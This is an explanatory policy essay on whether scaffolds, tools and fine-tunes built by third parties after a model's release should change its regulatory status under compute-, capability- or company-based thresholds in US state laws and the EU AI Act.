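# Whether third-party tools built after release should change an AI model's regulatory status

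## What can change after a model is released, and how a model gets its legal status

Some laws place heavier duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, the trained neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. These duties include assessing catastrophic risks, publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents. By August 2026, three US states and the European Union had such statutes, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), and a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives would add a federal one. Each statute needs a rule for deciding which models or developers fall under the heavier duties, and a model's or developer's classification under that rule is its regulatory status. After a model is released, other people keep building tools for it, and some of those tools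 let it do more than it could at release. Should the developer's status then change, and if not, does anybody else take on the duties?

Suppose a company trains Model M with 8×10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that computers carry out during training) and releases it. M scores 40 on a capability index, which combines results from many tests into a single number. In this example, the law's heavier duties start at a score of 60. Six months after the release, a developer with no tie to the company publishes software that runs M in a new way and raises its score to 65. The company has changed nothing and may not even know about the software.

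### What outsiders can add

A model in the strict sense is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights, which then determine how the model turns an input into an output. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file, search the web or keep notes from one day to the next unless other software does it. EU law makes a similar distinction. In its published answers on the AI Act, the European Commission treats a model as a component that becomes an "AI system" only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

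The software in M's case is a scaffold, a program around the model that plans steps, calls tools, keeps memory or runs several copies at once. A tool, or plugin, is a single function that the scaffold makes available to the model, such as a calculator, a web search or a connection to a company's database. Neither changes the model's weights, the list of numbers the developer released. Fine-tuning does change them, because the outside builder trains the model further on new examples.

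An outsider can also use more computing power on each answer, by letting the model write out longer reasoning or by running it many times on the same problem. Scaffolds usually do some of this, which is part of why they work.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, group together everyone who modifies another company's model by fine-tuning, scaffolding or similar means. They point out that these developers can raise risk, even without bad intent, by improving the model's capabilities or by weakening its safety features. The dispute over regulatory status is mostly about capability gains, but a law that relied only on a capability index would miss weakened safety features. For example, if an outside builder fine-tuned M so that it no longer refused requests for help with chemical weapons, M might still score 40.

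### One agent loop, step by step

The workings of a real scaffold help explain how a model with fixed weights can score 40 in January and 65 in July. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's own computer.

A user types a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the project. The scaffold assembles a longer text, the prompt, which contains general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folder the user is working in, and finally the request. It sends this prompt to the model. The model first outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the command-line tool and gives a command for printing the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the scaffold runs it, adds the command and the contents of the file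 to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again.

The input now contains the README, so the model can output an edit that fits the file. The scaffold makes the edit, appends the result to the input and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model outputs no tool call, only a message telling the user that the diagram is in place. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each one lengthens the prompt. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, Codex replaces the accumulated text with a shorter version when it passes a set length, then continues.

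The weights stay the same in every round, and only the input changes. The loop lets the model read and edit the README, whose contents it would otherwise have to guess. When a command fails, the error message goes into the next prompt, where it can lead to a corrected command. Codex also has a planning tool that keeps a list of steps, so a long job doesn't depend on getting everything right in one long answer.

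Repeated attempts also help. Suppose M gets a certain kind of programming task right on 40% of single attempts. A scaffold has M try five times, runs the project's own tests on every attempt and keeps one that passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.6^5, or about 8%, so the scaffold succeeds about 92% of the time. This takes five times as much computing. Real gains are smaller because attempts by one model tend to fail for the same reasons, and the method helps much less when there is no way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

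Codex comes from a model developer, but its design doesn't require that. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that the software can work with models other than OpenAI's. Users can also add their own tools. Bolin warns that Codex does not confine those tools to a protected area of the machine, as it does its own command-line tool, so they have to enforce their own limits. The model, the scaffold and the tool used to produce a single answer may therefore come from three separate parties.

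### Four ways to set a status

Most of the statutes start from training compute. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, New York and Illinois have adopted matching language, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 belongs in its more heavily regulated class. M is below both figures. The Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that compute is attractive because a developer can measure it easily and estimate it before training begins, and so knows early whether the law will apply. Its weakness is that it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The Center for Data Innovation adds that newer reasoning models do much of their computing while they answer questions, which the training total doesn't include. The total also leaves out the hundreds of rounds in an agent loop.

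A scaffold therefore cannot change a model's training compute. Fine-tuning does involve training, but the added operations don't necessarily count toward the original developer's total. SB 53, as reproduced in the legal database AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts computing power from later fine-tuning and other material modifications that "the developer applies". The European Commission likewise treats later training as part of the same model only if the original provider does it or has it done. M stays at 8×10^24 operations however much outsiders fine-tune it. If its own developer trained it further, using a little over 2×10^24 more operations, M would cross the EU threshold.

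A law can instead base a model's status on tests of what it does. An outsider's work could then change that status, provided that the rule lets testers use the outsider's scaffold and requires them to test again after release. Without a scaffold, M always scores 40. With the best published scaffold, it scores 65 in the sixth month and perhaps more in the twelfth. With a reference scaffold that is fixed in advance and used for every model, later inventions don't affect its score.

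A rule can also cover what a model could become. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, no longer in force, covered models that showed dangerous levels of performance or "could be easily modified to exhibit" them. If adding a scaffold counts as an easy modification, wording like this might have covered M from its first day, and the outside builder's success six months later would only prove it. This status is much less stable than one based on a compute figure, since the developer has to predict what outsiders will manage to do. Even an ordinary capability test has a timing problem. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* observes that it is generally impossible to measure a model's capabilities until after training, and that good tests of general ability are notoriously hard to build.

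The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of scaffold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares an existing capability index, the ECI, with pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training, so neither the reinforcement learning that the developer applies in the next stage nor an outside scaffold can change it. A legal threshold based on loss would therefore behave much like a compute threshold in M's case, although loss, unlike compute, measures something about the model's performance.

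Under a third approach, an authority decides model by model. The European Commission can designate a model as one with systemic risk, the EU's name for its heavier class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It can do this even if the model is below the compute threshold. Its criteria include the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of users, and the Commission adds in its answers that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". Third-party tools could therefore affect a designation, but only if officials treat them as part of the model's capabilities. A popular scaffold might also count by bringing the model more registered users.

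The last of the four is company size, which American states use on top of compute. Under SB 53 the heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", one that has crossed the compute threshold and, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also combines revenue above $500 million with very large training compute (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). An outsider's scaffold can affect this test only by changing the revenue that is counted. It might increase sales of access to a model enough to lift the developer over the threshold, or the developer might buy the outside builder, whose revenue would then count as an affiliate's. In California this doesn't affect M, because revenue matters only once a developer has a model above 10^26.

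The American statutes rely on two quantities that a scaffold barely changes, while EU law has provisions under which a scaffold might matter. California's definitions could change, because SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, and whether people outside the company can verify it. Both considerations favour compute over a test that depends on scaffolds not yet built.

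### Status, duties and whose duties

Someone who asks whether M "should be regulated now" may mean any of three questions, and answering one does very little to answer the others.

The question may be whether third-party tools change the status of M's developer. In the EU, that change would require the developer to test the model with up-to-date methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft, even though the developer had done nothing new.

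They may also be asking whether the developer's duties change while the model's status stays the same. If the company had trained M with 3×10^25 FLOP, the EU would presume M to be in the heavier class from the start, and the scaffold would not change its status. The scaffold would still matter, because the developer must manage systemic risks, which according to the Commission includes considering the model's use in agents. A 25-point jump would be hard to leave out of that assessment. In California, a frontier developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a model. As SB 53 is worded, the developer's own deployment triggers this duty, so a third party's scaffold alone would not.

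The remaining possibility is that the outside builder acquires duties. The Commission regards an outsider who modifies a model as the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capability or risk. Its rough indicator is training compute above a third of the original model's, and a scaffold uses no training compute. If the scaffold's author sells it together with M as a product, the author may instead have duties as a system provider under the EU's separate rules for AI systems. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a different rule for fine-tunes. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the final version would have treated a fine-tune of a covered model as a covered model itself once the further training reached 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

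The policy options that Williams and colleagues compare show that a model's class and the duties of those who modify it are separate questions. Lawmakers could put obligations directly on the people who modify models. They could require the original developers to guard against modifications, for example by limiting which ones their customers can make. Or they could pass no new rules and clarify how the ordinary law of negligence and harm applies. Williams and colleagues expect that some requirements on original developers will be necessary, and think that rules for modifiers may be warranted where modifiers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. None of these options requires M to change class. A legislature could leave the obligations of M's developer unchanged and require the scaffold's author to test the scaffold with M before publishing it. It could also move M into the heavier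 class and put no obligations on the scaffold's author, who might be a student working alone.

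## The view that status should depend only on the developer

On this view, the regulatory status of Model M's developer should not change when a third party's scaffold raises M's score from 40 to 65. The developer trained M with 8×10^24 operations, released it and has done nothing since, and the law should classify the developer by those facts alone. Supporters disagree about which facts matter. Some look at the training run and any changes the developer later makes to the model. Others would look at the company instead of individual models, and above all at what it spends on AI, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*.

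### Answering for one's own training run

The main moral argument for the position is that a party should answer for what it does. M's developer chose the training data, the size of the run and the form of release, but not the scaffold. If M is an open-weight model, the developer also cannot take it back from the person who wrote the scaffold, and some of the heavier duties would make little sense. Securing a model against theft, for example, is pointless once anyone can download it. The developer of a hosted model has more control because it can cut off a scaffold's access. The argument that the developer lacks control is therefore strongest for open-weight models. This is a difficulty for the position, because nobody can switch those models off if the scaffold turns out to be dangerous.

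Critics can answer that releasing a general-purpose model is itself an act by the developer, who releases it so that people will build on it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that developers already try to anticipate outside improvements when they test a model, though they cannot predict every use. A defender can grant this and still oppose a change of status, because the developer should test foreseeable scaffolds before release and had no way to act on the others.

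The argument that developers need notice is stronger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, uses the term "determination time" for the moment when someone can first measure the quantity a law relies on. For compute that moment comes before training, for test results after it, and for a model's effects on the world only after release. By then it is too late to meet some duties. If M entered the heavier class in its sixth month, the developer could not go back and vet the training data or guard the training run against spies. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a company that knows it will cross a threshold can set up strong cybersecurity before the run begins.

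The closer a model is to a threshold, the less notice its developer gets. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) argue in *Scoping and Definitions Comments* that a developer can usually tell whether a law covers it when the difference is an order of magnitude. M is 12.5 times below the American threshold of 10^26 operations, so its developer can be confident that M doesn't meet it. But M is only 20% below the EU's threshold of 10^25, so its status there could depend on whether the developer has to count operations used to generate synthetic training data or to repeat part of a failed run.

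Supporters also say that compute is easy to verify. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9×10^20 operations. At that speed, M's training would have taken about 42,000 chip-weeks, or 4,200 chips for ten weeks. It would have taken more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A cloud company that rented out the chips could confirm such a figure without seeing M's design or data. An inspector verifying a status that depends on the best scaffold would have to find the promising scaffolds, decide how much computing to allow each, run M with all of them, and start again when somebody published a new one.

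Regulators have made little use of this advantage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* even describes one way in which training compute is harder to verify than test results, contrary to the usual view. Outsiders can rerun a test on a model, but checking its training compute may require monitoring the developer's machines.

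Experts also disagree on what to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage, because later fine-tuning usually adds only around 1% and is repeated by many different parties. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that leaving out repeated computations and discarded branches would let developers hide large parts of their work. Ball and Ramakrishnan report estimates from 2025 that put post-training at 10 to 20% of the total and rising. For a model as close to the line as M, that share alone could determine which side it falls on. A regulator could verify compute with little effort, but none has done so yet.

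The last argument is about fairness. Suppose M came from a twelve-person startup that gave its weights away. If status depended on the best available scaffold, a stranger could subject the startup to risk assessments and incident reporting at any time by building a better scaffold, and a competitor could do so on purpose. The startup would have to track everything anyone built on M to know its status. Heim and Koessler think that even remeasuring compute for every fine-tuned version would be extremely burdensome and would greatly increase the number of regulated parties.

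They still want developers to test models with outside improvements in place, and to repeat the tests periodically, but they want the threshold itself to ignore those improvements. This is the sensible form of the argument, because a model is no less dangerous to everyone else when regulating the startup would be unfair. The argument may also justify lighter duties for small developers better than it justifies no duties. Arnold and Bernardo list several ways to lighten duties, including tiered requirements and exemptions that a regulator grants case by case.

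### What each kind of definition does with a scaffold

The Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* groups training compute, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) and the size of the training dataset as technical inputs that a legal definition can use. All three are settled when the developer finishes training, and the Institute considers compute the best of them and the others useful as backups. This helps explain why the view relies so heavily on compute. The Institute also warns of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people aim at it. A developer that wanted to avoid the EU's heavier class could stop training just short of 10^25 operations and put its remaining effort into a scaffold, which the compute count would not include.

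Measuring a model's capability directly removes the risk that a proxy will stop reflecting that capability, but it makes the model's regulatory status depend on which scaffold the tester chooses.

Drafts of California's vetoed SB 1047 show that a definition can account for some technical progress without making a model's status depend on any single outsider's tool. The May 2024 version covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform like a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. This was one of two criteria joined by "or", so the definition would have covered smaller models as training methods improved. A single outsider's scaffold would hardly have mattered, because the test was what a given amount of training could be expected to yield. Legislators later dropped this clause, added a minimum training cost of $100 million, and required models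 to meet both criteria. That version would have covered fewer models as computing became cheaper.

The Institute also discusses an "epistemic element", which is how well regulators understand a model, regardless of what its developer knew. The precedent is the Toxic Substances Control Act, under which the US Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known chemicals, and any substance not on the list counts as new and needs a licence. An AI law on this pattern would move models out of the more heavily regulated class as officials became familiar with them.

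A scaffold complicates the idea because it can make a known model behave in new ways. If the official list included only sets of weights, M would remain a known model whatever people built around it. If it included combinations of model and scaffold, every new scaffold would reopen the question of M's status, and M's developer would lose the notice that this view is meant to protect.

Compute is thus a crude measure, but one that third parties cannot change. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) prefer to define the frontier by performance, and they include whole systems as well as models. But they accept that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why regulators often choose compute, revenue or spending.

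### A threshold that goes out of date

A fixed status is predictable, but it goes out of date when a model's capability rises without new training, as M's did. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference, the computing a model uses when it runs.

The problem predates current scaffolds. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasoned at length before answering and beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell outside SB 1047's definition. They also doubt that hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model merely because each took less compute to train.

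A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, although the original threshold was meant for a handful.

Arnold and Bernardo have a good reply to part of this. They point out that when two models use equal computing power to answer a question, the one that took more compute to train usually does better. A scaffold that takes M from 40 to 65 might take a larger model from 60 to 80, and M would still be well behind. M's status is correct if a legislature wants to watch the most advanced models, whatever they can do. But if it wants to watch every model that can give real help with a chemical weapon, M's rank doesn't show that M can safely be left out. Existing law contains both aims. The EU defines high-impact capabilities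 by comparison with the most advanced models, while American statutes describe catastrophic risks in absolute terms, such as mass casualties. Much of the disagreement about stale thresholds is about which of these aims the law should serve.

Defenders of a fixed status also propose revising the definition regularly. Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, and expect a law without it to miss its targets before long. They acknowledge that companies resist updates because they fear surprises, that legislators resist them because they fear an agency will exceed its powers, and that agencies may lack the expertise. They therefore recommend reviews on a predictable schedule, a named body with enough staff to carry them out, and a purpose clause that limits how far the definition can move. A regulator that saw scaffolds making mid-sized models more capable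 could then lower the EU threshold to 5×10^24. M would enter the class with every other model of its size, through a public process rather than through one third party's actions.

Revision is slow, however. An American federal agency normally needs between several months and several years to change a rule, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, and M's scaffold took six months. Changing a number is also easier than changing what it measures. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers by their theoretical operations per second. The Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly as ordinary computers improved, and eventually the measure became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective at best for several years. An agency that can only adjust a compute threshold might have the same problem, because a court could find that it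 had no authority to consider anything else. The EU has more flexibility because the Commission can amend its threshold itself.

A law can also leave the class unchanged and let the duties within it adapt. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers monitor AI agent leaderboards, code-sharing sites and social media, and reassess their released models when someone finds a new way to get more capability out of them. For a company already in the heavier class, this deals with most of the problem without a dispute over status. It doesn't address M, because M's developer is outside the class and has none of these duties.

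Heim and Koessler come closest to an answer for models like M. They regard compute as an initial filter that selects models for closer examination, after which capability tests should decide the serious obligations. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without such a filter, regulators would run thousands of evaluations on models that foreseeably pose no risk. A filter at 10^25 operations would still exclude M before anyone tested it. But Heim and Koessler also hold that a crude measure should trigger only light, provisional requirements, and that principle would allow a much lower threshold with very few requirements. A developer whose model exceeded 10^24 operations might face only a notification requirement and one round of testing. The developer would know this in advance, and regulators would at least know that M existed.

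### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the problem is using the model as the legal unit at all. In their sample statute, a company is a "covered frontier developer" if it spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and a legislature could instead count only spending on computing. Unlike SB 53's revenue test, the spending test applies even to a company with no model above a compute threshold.

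One of their reasons is that a rule requiring a report for each new model needs a definition of "new", which is hard to write now that companies produce new systems by fine-tuning old models, combining them and building software around them. Under a strict definition, companies would have to report every small adjustment to a scaffold, while a loose one would miss large gains. A law that covers the company doesn't need to define a new model. It can require a report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in anything the company is training, storing or deploying, and a further report when the company makes a major decision between those dates.

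Supporters of this view also worry that regulating models for dangerous capabilities gives developers a reason not to look for those capabilities. A spending test removes that reason, because the company's status doesn't depend on what it finds. They add that some risks, such as the theft of a training method or an employee sabotaging a safety system, have little to do with any particular model.

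Supporters of this view prefer to compare AI regulation with financial regulation. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so American law regulates many banks as institutions. By contrast, a drug maker's actions seldom make a drug riskier after it leaves the factory, so the law regulates drugs individually. The comparison with finance suits hosted models, which the developer runs and changes every day, but it suits open-weight models less well. Like a shipped drug, an open-weight model is out of its developer's control after release, but other people can keep making it more powerful.

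How M is regulated depends on who trained it. The computing for its final training run cost about $5.6 million at the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler use. If a company that spends $3 billion a year trained M as a side project, that company is covered from the start. The scaffold doesn't change the company's status, but the company should include a jump from 40 to 65 in its next regular report if it knows about the jump. The sample duties to report between regular reports would not apply unless the company made a relevant decision of its own, such as building the scaffold into one of its products.

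If the twelve-person startup trained M, the startup is exempt whether M scores 40, 65 or 90. At the same prices, a company could do more than 170 training runs like M's in a year before its computing costs alone reached $1 billion.

### Companies below the line

The easier objection to answer is that a large developer might evade regulation by dividing its research among subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, for instance in banking and labour law, and that such manoeuvres would be easy to spot because only a few firms could plausibly be at the frontier.

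The exemption for small firms is harder to object to, because it is part of the purpose of company-level tests. a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* argues for such tests as a way to protect startups. The firm invests in startups, but the concern is reasonable, and Ball and Ramakrishnan share it. They add that a high spending threshold directs scarce government expertise to the companies that most need watching.

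*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* nevertheless calls generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable". It cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built highly influential models despite its small size. It also warns that tests of company size will sweep in large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI research spending avoids this second problem, since a supermarket chain with a chatbot would spend nowhere near $1 billion, but it can still miss small developers of influential models. A 2026 commentary in Lawfare places DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers of open-weight models at or near the frontier, at a fraction of the cost.

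A rule based only on the developer can also miss outside builders. Goemans and colleagues cite cases in which groups with few resources built strong systems on top of existing models, including systems that search for security flaws, and they note that the method for building a scaffold spreads freely once people know it. They support regulation of companies as a foundation, but find that it works poorly for open-weight models and for development so scattered that no one organisation is responsible. If ten people downloaded M, wrote the scaffold and sold the result as a hacking tool, they would spend far less than $1 billion. Even a company that spent $2 billion on scaffolds might escape the sample statute, which counts only work intended "to develop or train" models. The proposal was supposed to make the boundary around the model irrelevant, but the definition of spending still depends on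 it.

A mixed trigger would narrow the gap somewhat. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a law that covers everything a developer does if it has at least one model above 10^26 operations. The law would cover M if its maker also had a larger model. Another Lawfare commentary says the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory body for the industry. Such a body would bind all frontier developers, but someone would still have to decide which companies those are.

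None of these arrangements covers a small developer whose model becomes dangerous when a small builder adds tools to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier. They think a separate company-level regime might work if only a manageable number of firms were producing such systems, but they doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Once there are too many firms, they recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. They still want the largest developers regulated, because the most powerful systems will bring risks of their own.

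## The view that status should follow measured capability

On this view, the law should classify M by what people can do with it. If the threshold for the heavier duties is a score of 60, M should carry them once it scores 65, whether its developer or a third party wrote the scaffold. If someone uses M to break into a hospital's network, the damage is the same either way. Opponents dispute the argument's assumption that a score M reaches only with someone else's scaffold counts as M's score.

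The EU AI Act already classifies models by capability. It puts a model in the more heavily regulated class if the model has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. Using more than 10^25 operations in training only creates a presumption that a model has them. *Recital 111* states that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release, and supporters of this view want regulators to act on that later understanding.

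### Training compute as a weakening guide

Some of the best recent evidence against relying on compute comes from a developer. In a December 2026 post, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss and discussed how to measure progress at the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives a detailed account. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run, even if it did not limit the speed of its research.

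The American statutes use the same 10^26 figure. Anthropic's count includes training after pretraining, so the low numbers don't come from omitting that stage. The statement covers only "most" models, however, and a reply in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that it is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models having used more. Kaplan also still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and synthetic data use so much of it. His evidence therefore weakens the case for a threshold on single training runs much more than the case for a test based on a company's total spending.

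Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOPs, the obvious fix, would still miss M. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company has recommended that threshold since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes its training is more efficient. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports an objection from Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, that the lower threshold could impose costs on smaller developers and help richer ones.

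Kaplan's figures on pretraining loss are similar evidence against any measure that is final before training ends. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, where a lower number means a better model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and its o3 had 0.902, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI capability index, and GPT-4.5 scored 137. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't reflect.

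Kaplan also thinks a broad capability score is harder to manipulate than pretraining loss. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer can make that number look worse at almost no cost. A developer that wanted to look weaker on a capability score would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. He would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores, targeted tests and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

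His proposals concern limits that companies would set for themselves, and his evidence concerns improvements that developers made to their own models. That evidence shows that a compute figure can be a poor guide to capability, but not that an outsider's improvement should count against the original developer. Supporters need their argument about equal danger to justify that further claim.

### One score from many tests

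Regulators can't apply a capability rule without a number. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) explains how they could calculate one. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the proposal as one of six external studies meant to inform how the AI Act works in practice, but it isn't Commission policy.

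The regulator starts with a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The worked example has 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (knowledge across many subjects), GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (difficult mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). A five-point gap may be large on one benchmark and trivial on another, so the regulator rescales each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread.

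The next step is principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the columns that best separates the models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this sum can serve as a measure of general capability. In the example, it accounts for 69% of the variation in the rescaled results, and the four benchmarks receive almost equal weight. Once the rescaling is included in the weights, the regulator multiplies each benchmark result, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, by a fixed number: 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. It then adds the four products and subtracts 5.25.

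The regulator sets the threshold by choosing a reference model that it considers borderline and using that model's score. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an illustration, which gives a threshold of 0.99. Mistral Large scored 0.94, below the threshold. Under the formula, another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond alone would have raised its score to 0.99.

The overall ranking is fairly stable. When Hobbhahn and colleagues removed any one benchmark, the new order agreed closely with the old one (a Kendall's tau of 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 means an identical order). That is less reassuring for a model near the threshold, such as Mistral Large, because models there can still change places.

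Their example also shows that a faulty test can badly understate a model's capability. DeepSeek-R1 came third from last, below one of the small Llama 2 models, because it kept running out of tokens (the units of text a model produces) before it submitted an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their test was broken. A regulator that relied on the result would have exempted a strong model because of how it was run.

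They suggest testing in stages to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro drops out first, followed by any that scores below 40% on GPQA-diamond and below 45% on MATH-level-5. Only the remaining models take the expensive tests, in which they work as agents on software and machine-learning tasks. The percentages are illustrative. The order is a problem for a model like M because the early tests use no scaffold, so M could drop out before anyone had tried it with one.

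For the agent tests, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a modest reference scaffold with a command line, a Python tool and a code-editing tool. They want to compare models rather than find each one's limit, so they don't look for the best scaffold available. The reference scaffold would follow general trends without lagging far behind. Under their proposal, the new scaffold that takes M to 65 would change nothing at first. If its method became common, the regulator would add it to the reference scaffold, and every model would then be tested with it.

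### How a retest would work

A regulator that wanted to count outside scaffolds sooner should run the retests itself or appoint a laboratory to run them, because M's developer has no reason to search for tools that would increase its own duties. This would also partly answer the complaint that a twelve-person startup would have to track everything anyone built on its model. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let developers test their own models, but if the regulator got much better results with the methods a developer claimed to have used, the regulator's results would take precedence.

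Hobbhahn and colleagues would revise the benchmarks, thresholds and test instructions every six months, and the retests could follow the same schedule. The regulator could add a test when someone reports an unusually large gain.

The choice of scaffolds is harder. If the regulator uses only an old reference scaffold, it will keep recording 40 for M. If it accepts the best result anyone has reported, it will compare a model that thousands of people have worked on with one that nobody has tried to improve. A reasonable compromise is a short public list of scaffolds that are open to the public and work with several models. The regulator could run every model near the threshold with all of them and count each model's best result.

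The tests also need a spending limit for each task. A scaffold that makes five attempts will usually beat one that makes a single attempt, so without a limit the results would partly reflect the regulator's budget. Unequal test conditions already make published comparisons difficult. On the index in Kaplan's post, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, but 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in public ones. The difference in configuration could easily explain the three-point gap.

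The cost of testing looks manageable. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark as too expensive if one run costs more than $1,000. At that limit, running six benchmarks with five scaffolds each would cost up to $30,000 per model, or $3 million for a round of 100 models. Repeated attempts would add to the cost, and so would replacing benchmarks that have become too easy. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark once the three best models came within one percentage point of its maximum, and in May 2025 they thought HumanEval might already be too easy. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

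Suppose the new scaffold appears in M's sixth month and the next round of tests falls in the ninth. M scores 65. The regulator repeats the test in the tenth month, confirms the result and gives the developer three months to prepare. The duties start in the thirteenth month, seven months after the scaffold came out.

### Fixed and relative bars

Whether M enters the class depends on what the regulator compares M's score with. Suppose the same scaffold also raises the score of the leading model, N, from 60 to 72.

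| Rule for entering the class | Before the scaffold (M 40, N 60) | With the scaffold (M 65, N 72) |
|---|---|---|
| Score at least 60 | M is outside | M is inside |
| Match the leading model | Bar at 60, M is outside | Bar at 72, M is outside |
| Come within 10 points of the leading model | Bar at 50, M is outside | Bar at 62, M is inside |

M now meets the fixed bar, regardless of N's score. Under a bar that requires M to match N, the scaffold has not changed M's status, because N is still ahead. If a scaffold added 15 points to every model, no ranking or gap would change, so no model's status would change under any relative bar, even though every model had become more capable. The third rule gives a different answer for M because this scaffold helps M more than N, narrowing the gap between them from 20 points to 7.

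A relative threshold works only if the regulator tests both models under the same conditions. The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with those "recorded in the most advanced" models. If the record still lists N's score as 60 and someone tests M with the new scaffold, M will seem to have overtaken N. The regulator therefore has to retest the leading models whenever it retests M.

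Hobbhahn and colleagues would set the threshold between the weakest model in a group of "most advanced" models and the strongest model outside it. This is more lenient than requiring models to match the leading model, but much depends on which models count as part of the group. The threshold would move every six months to keep up with the group, and models that fell below it could leave the class.

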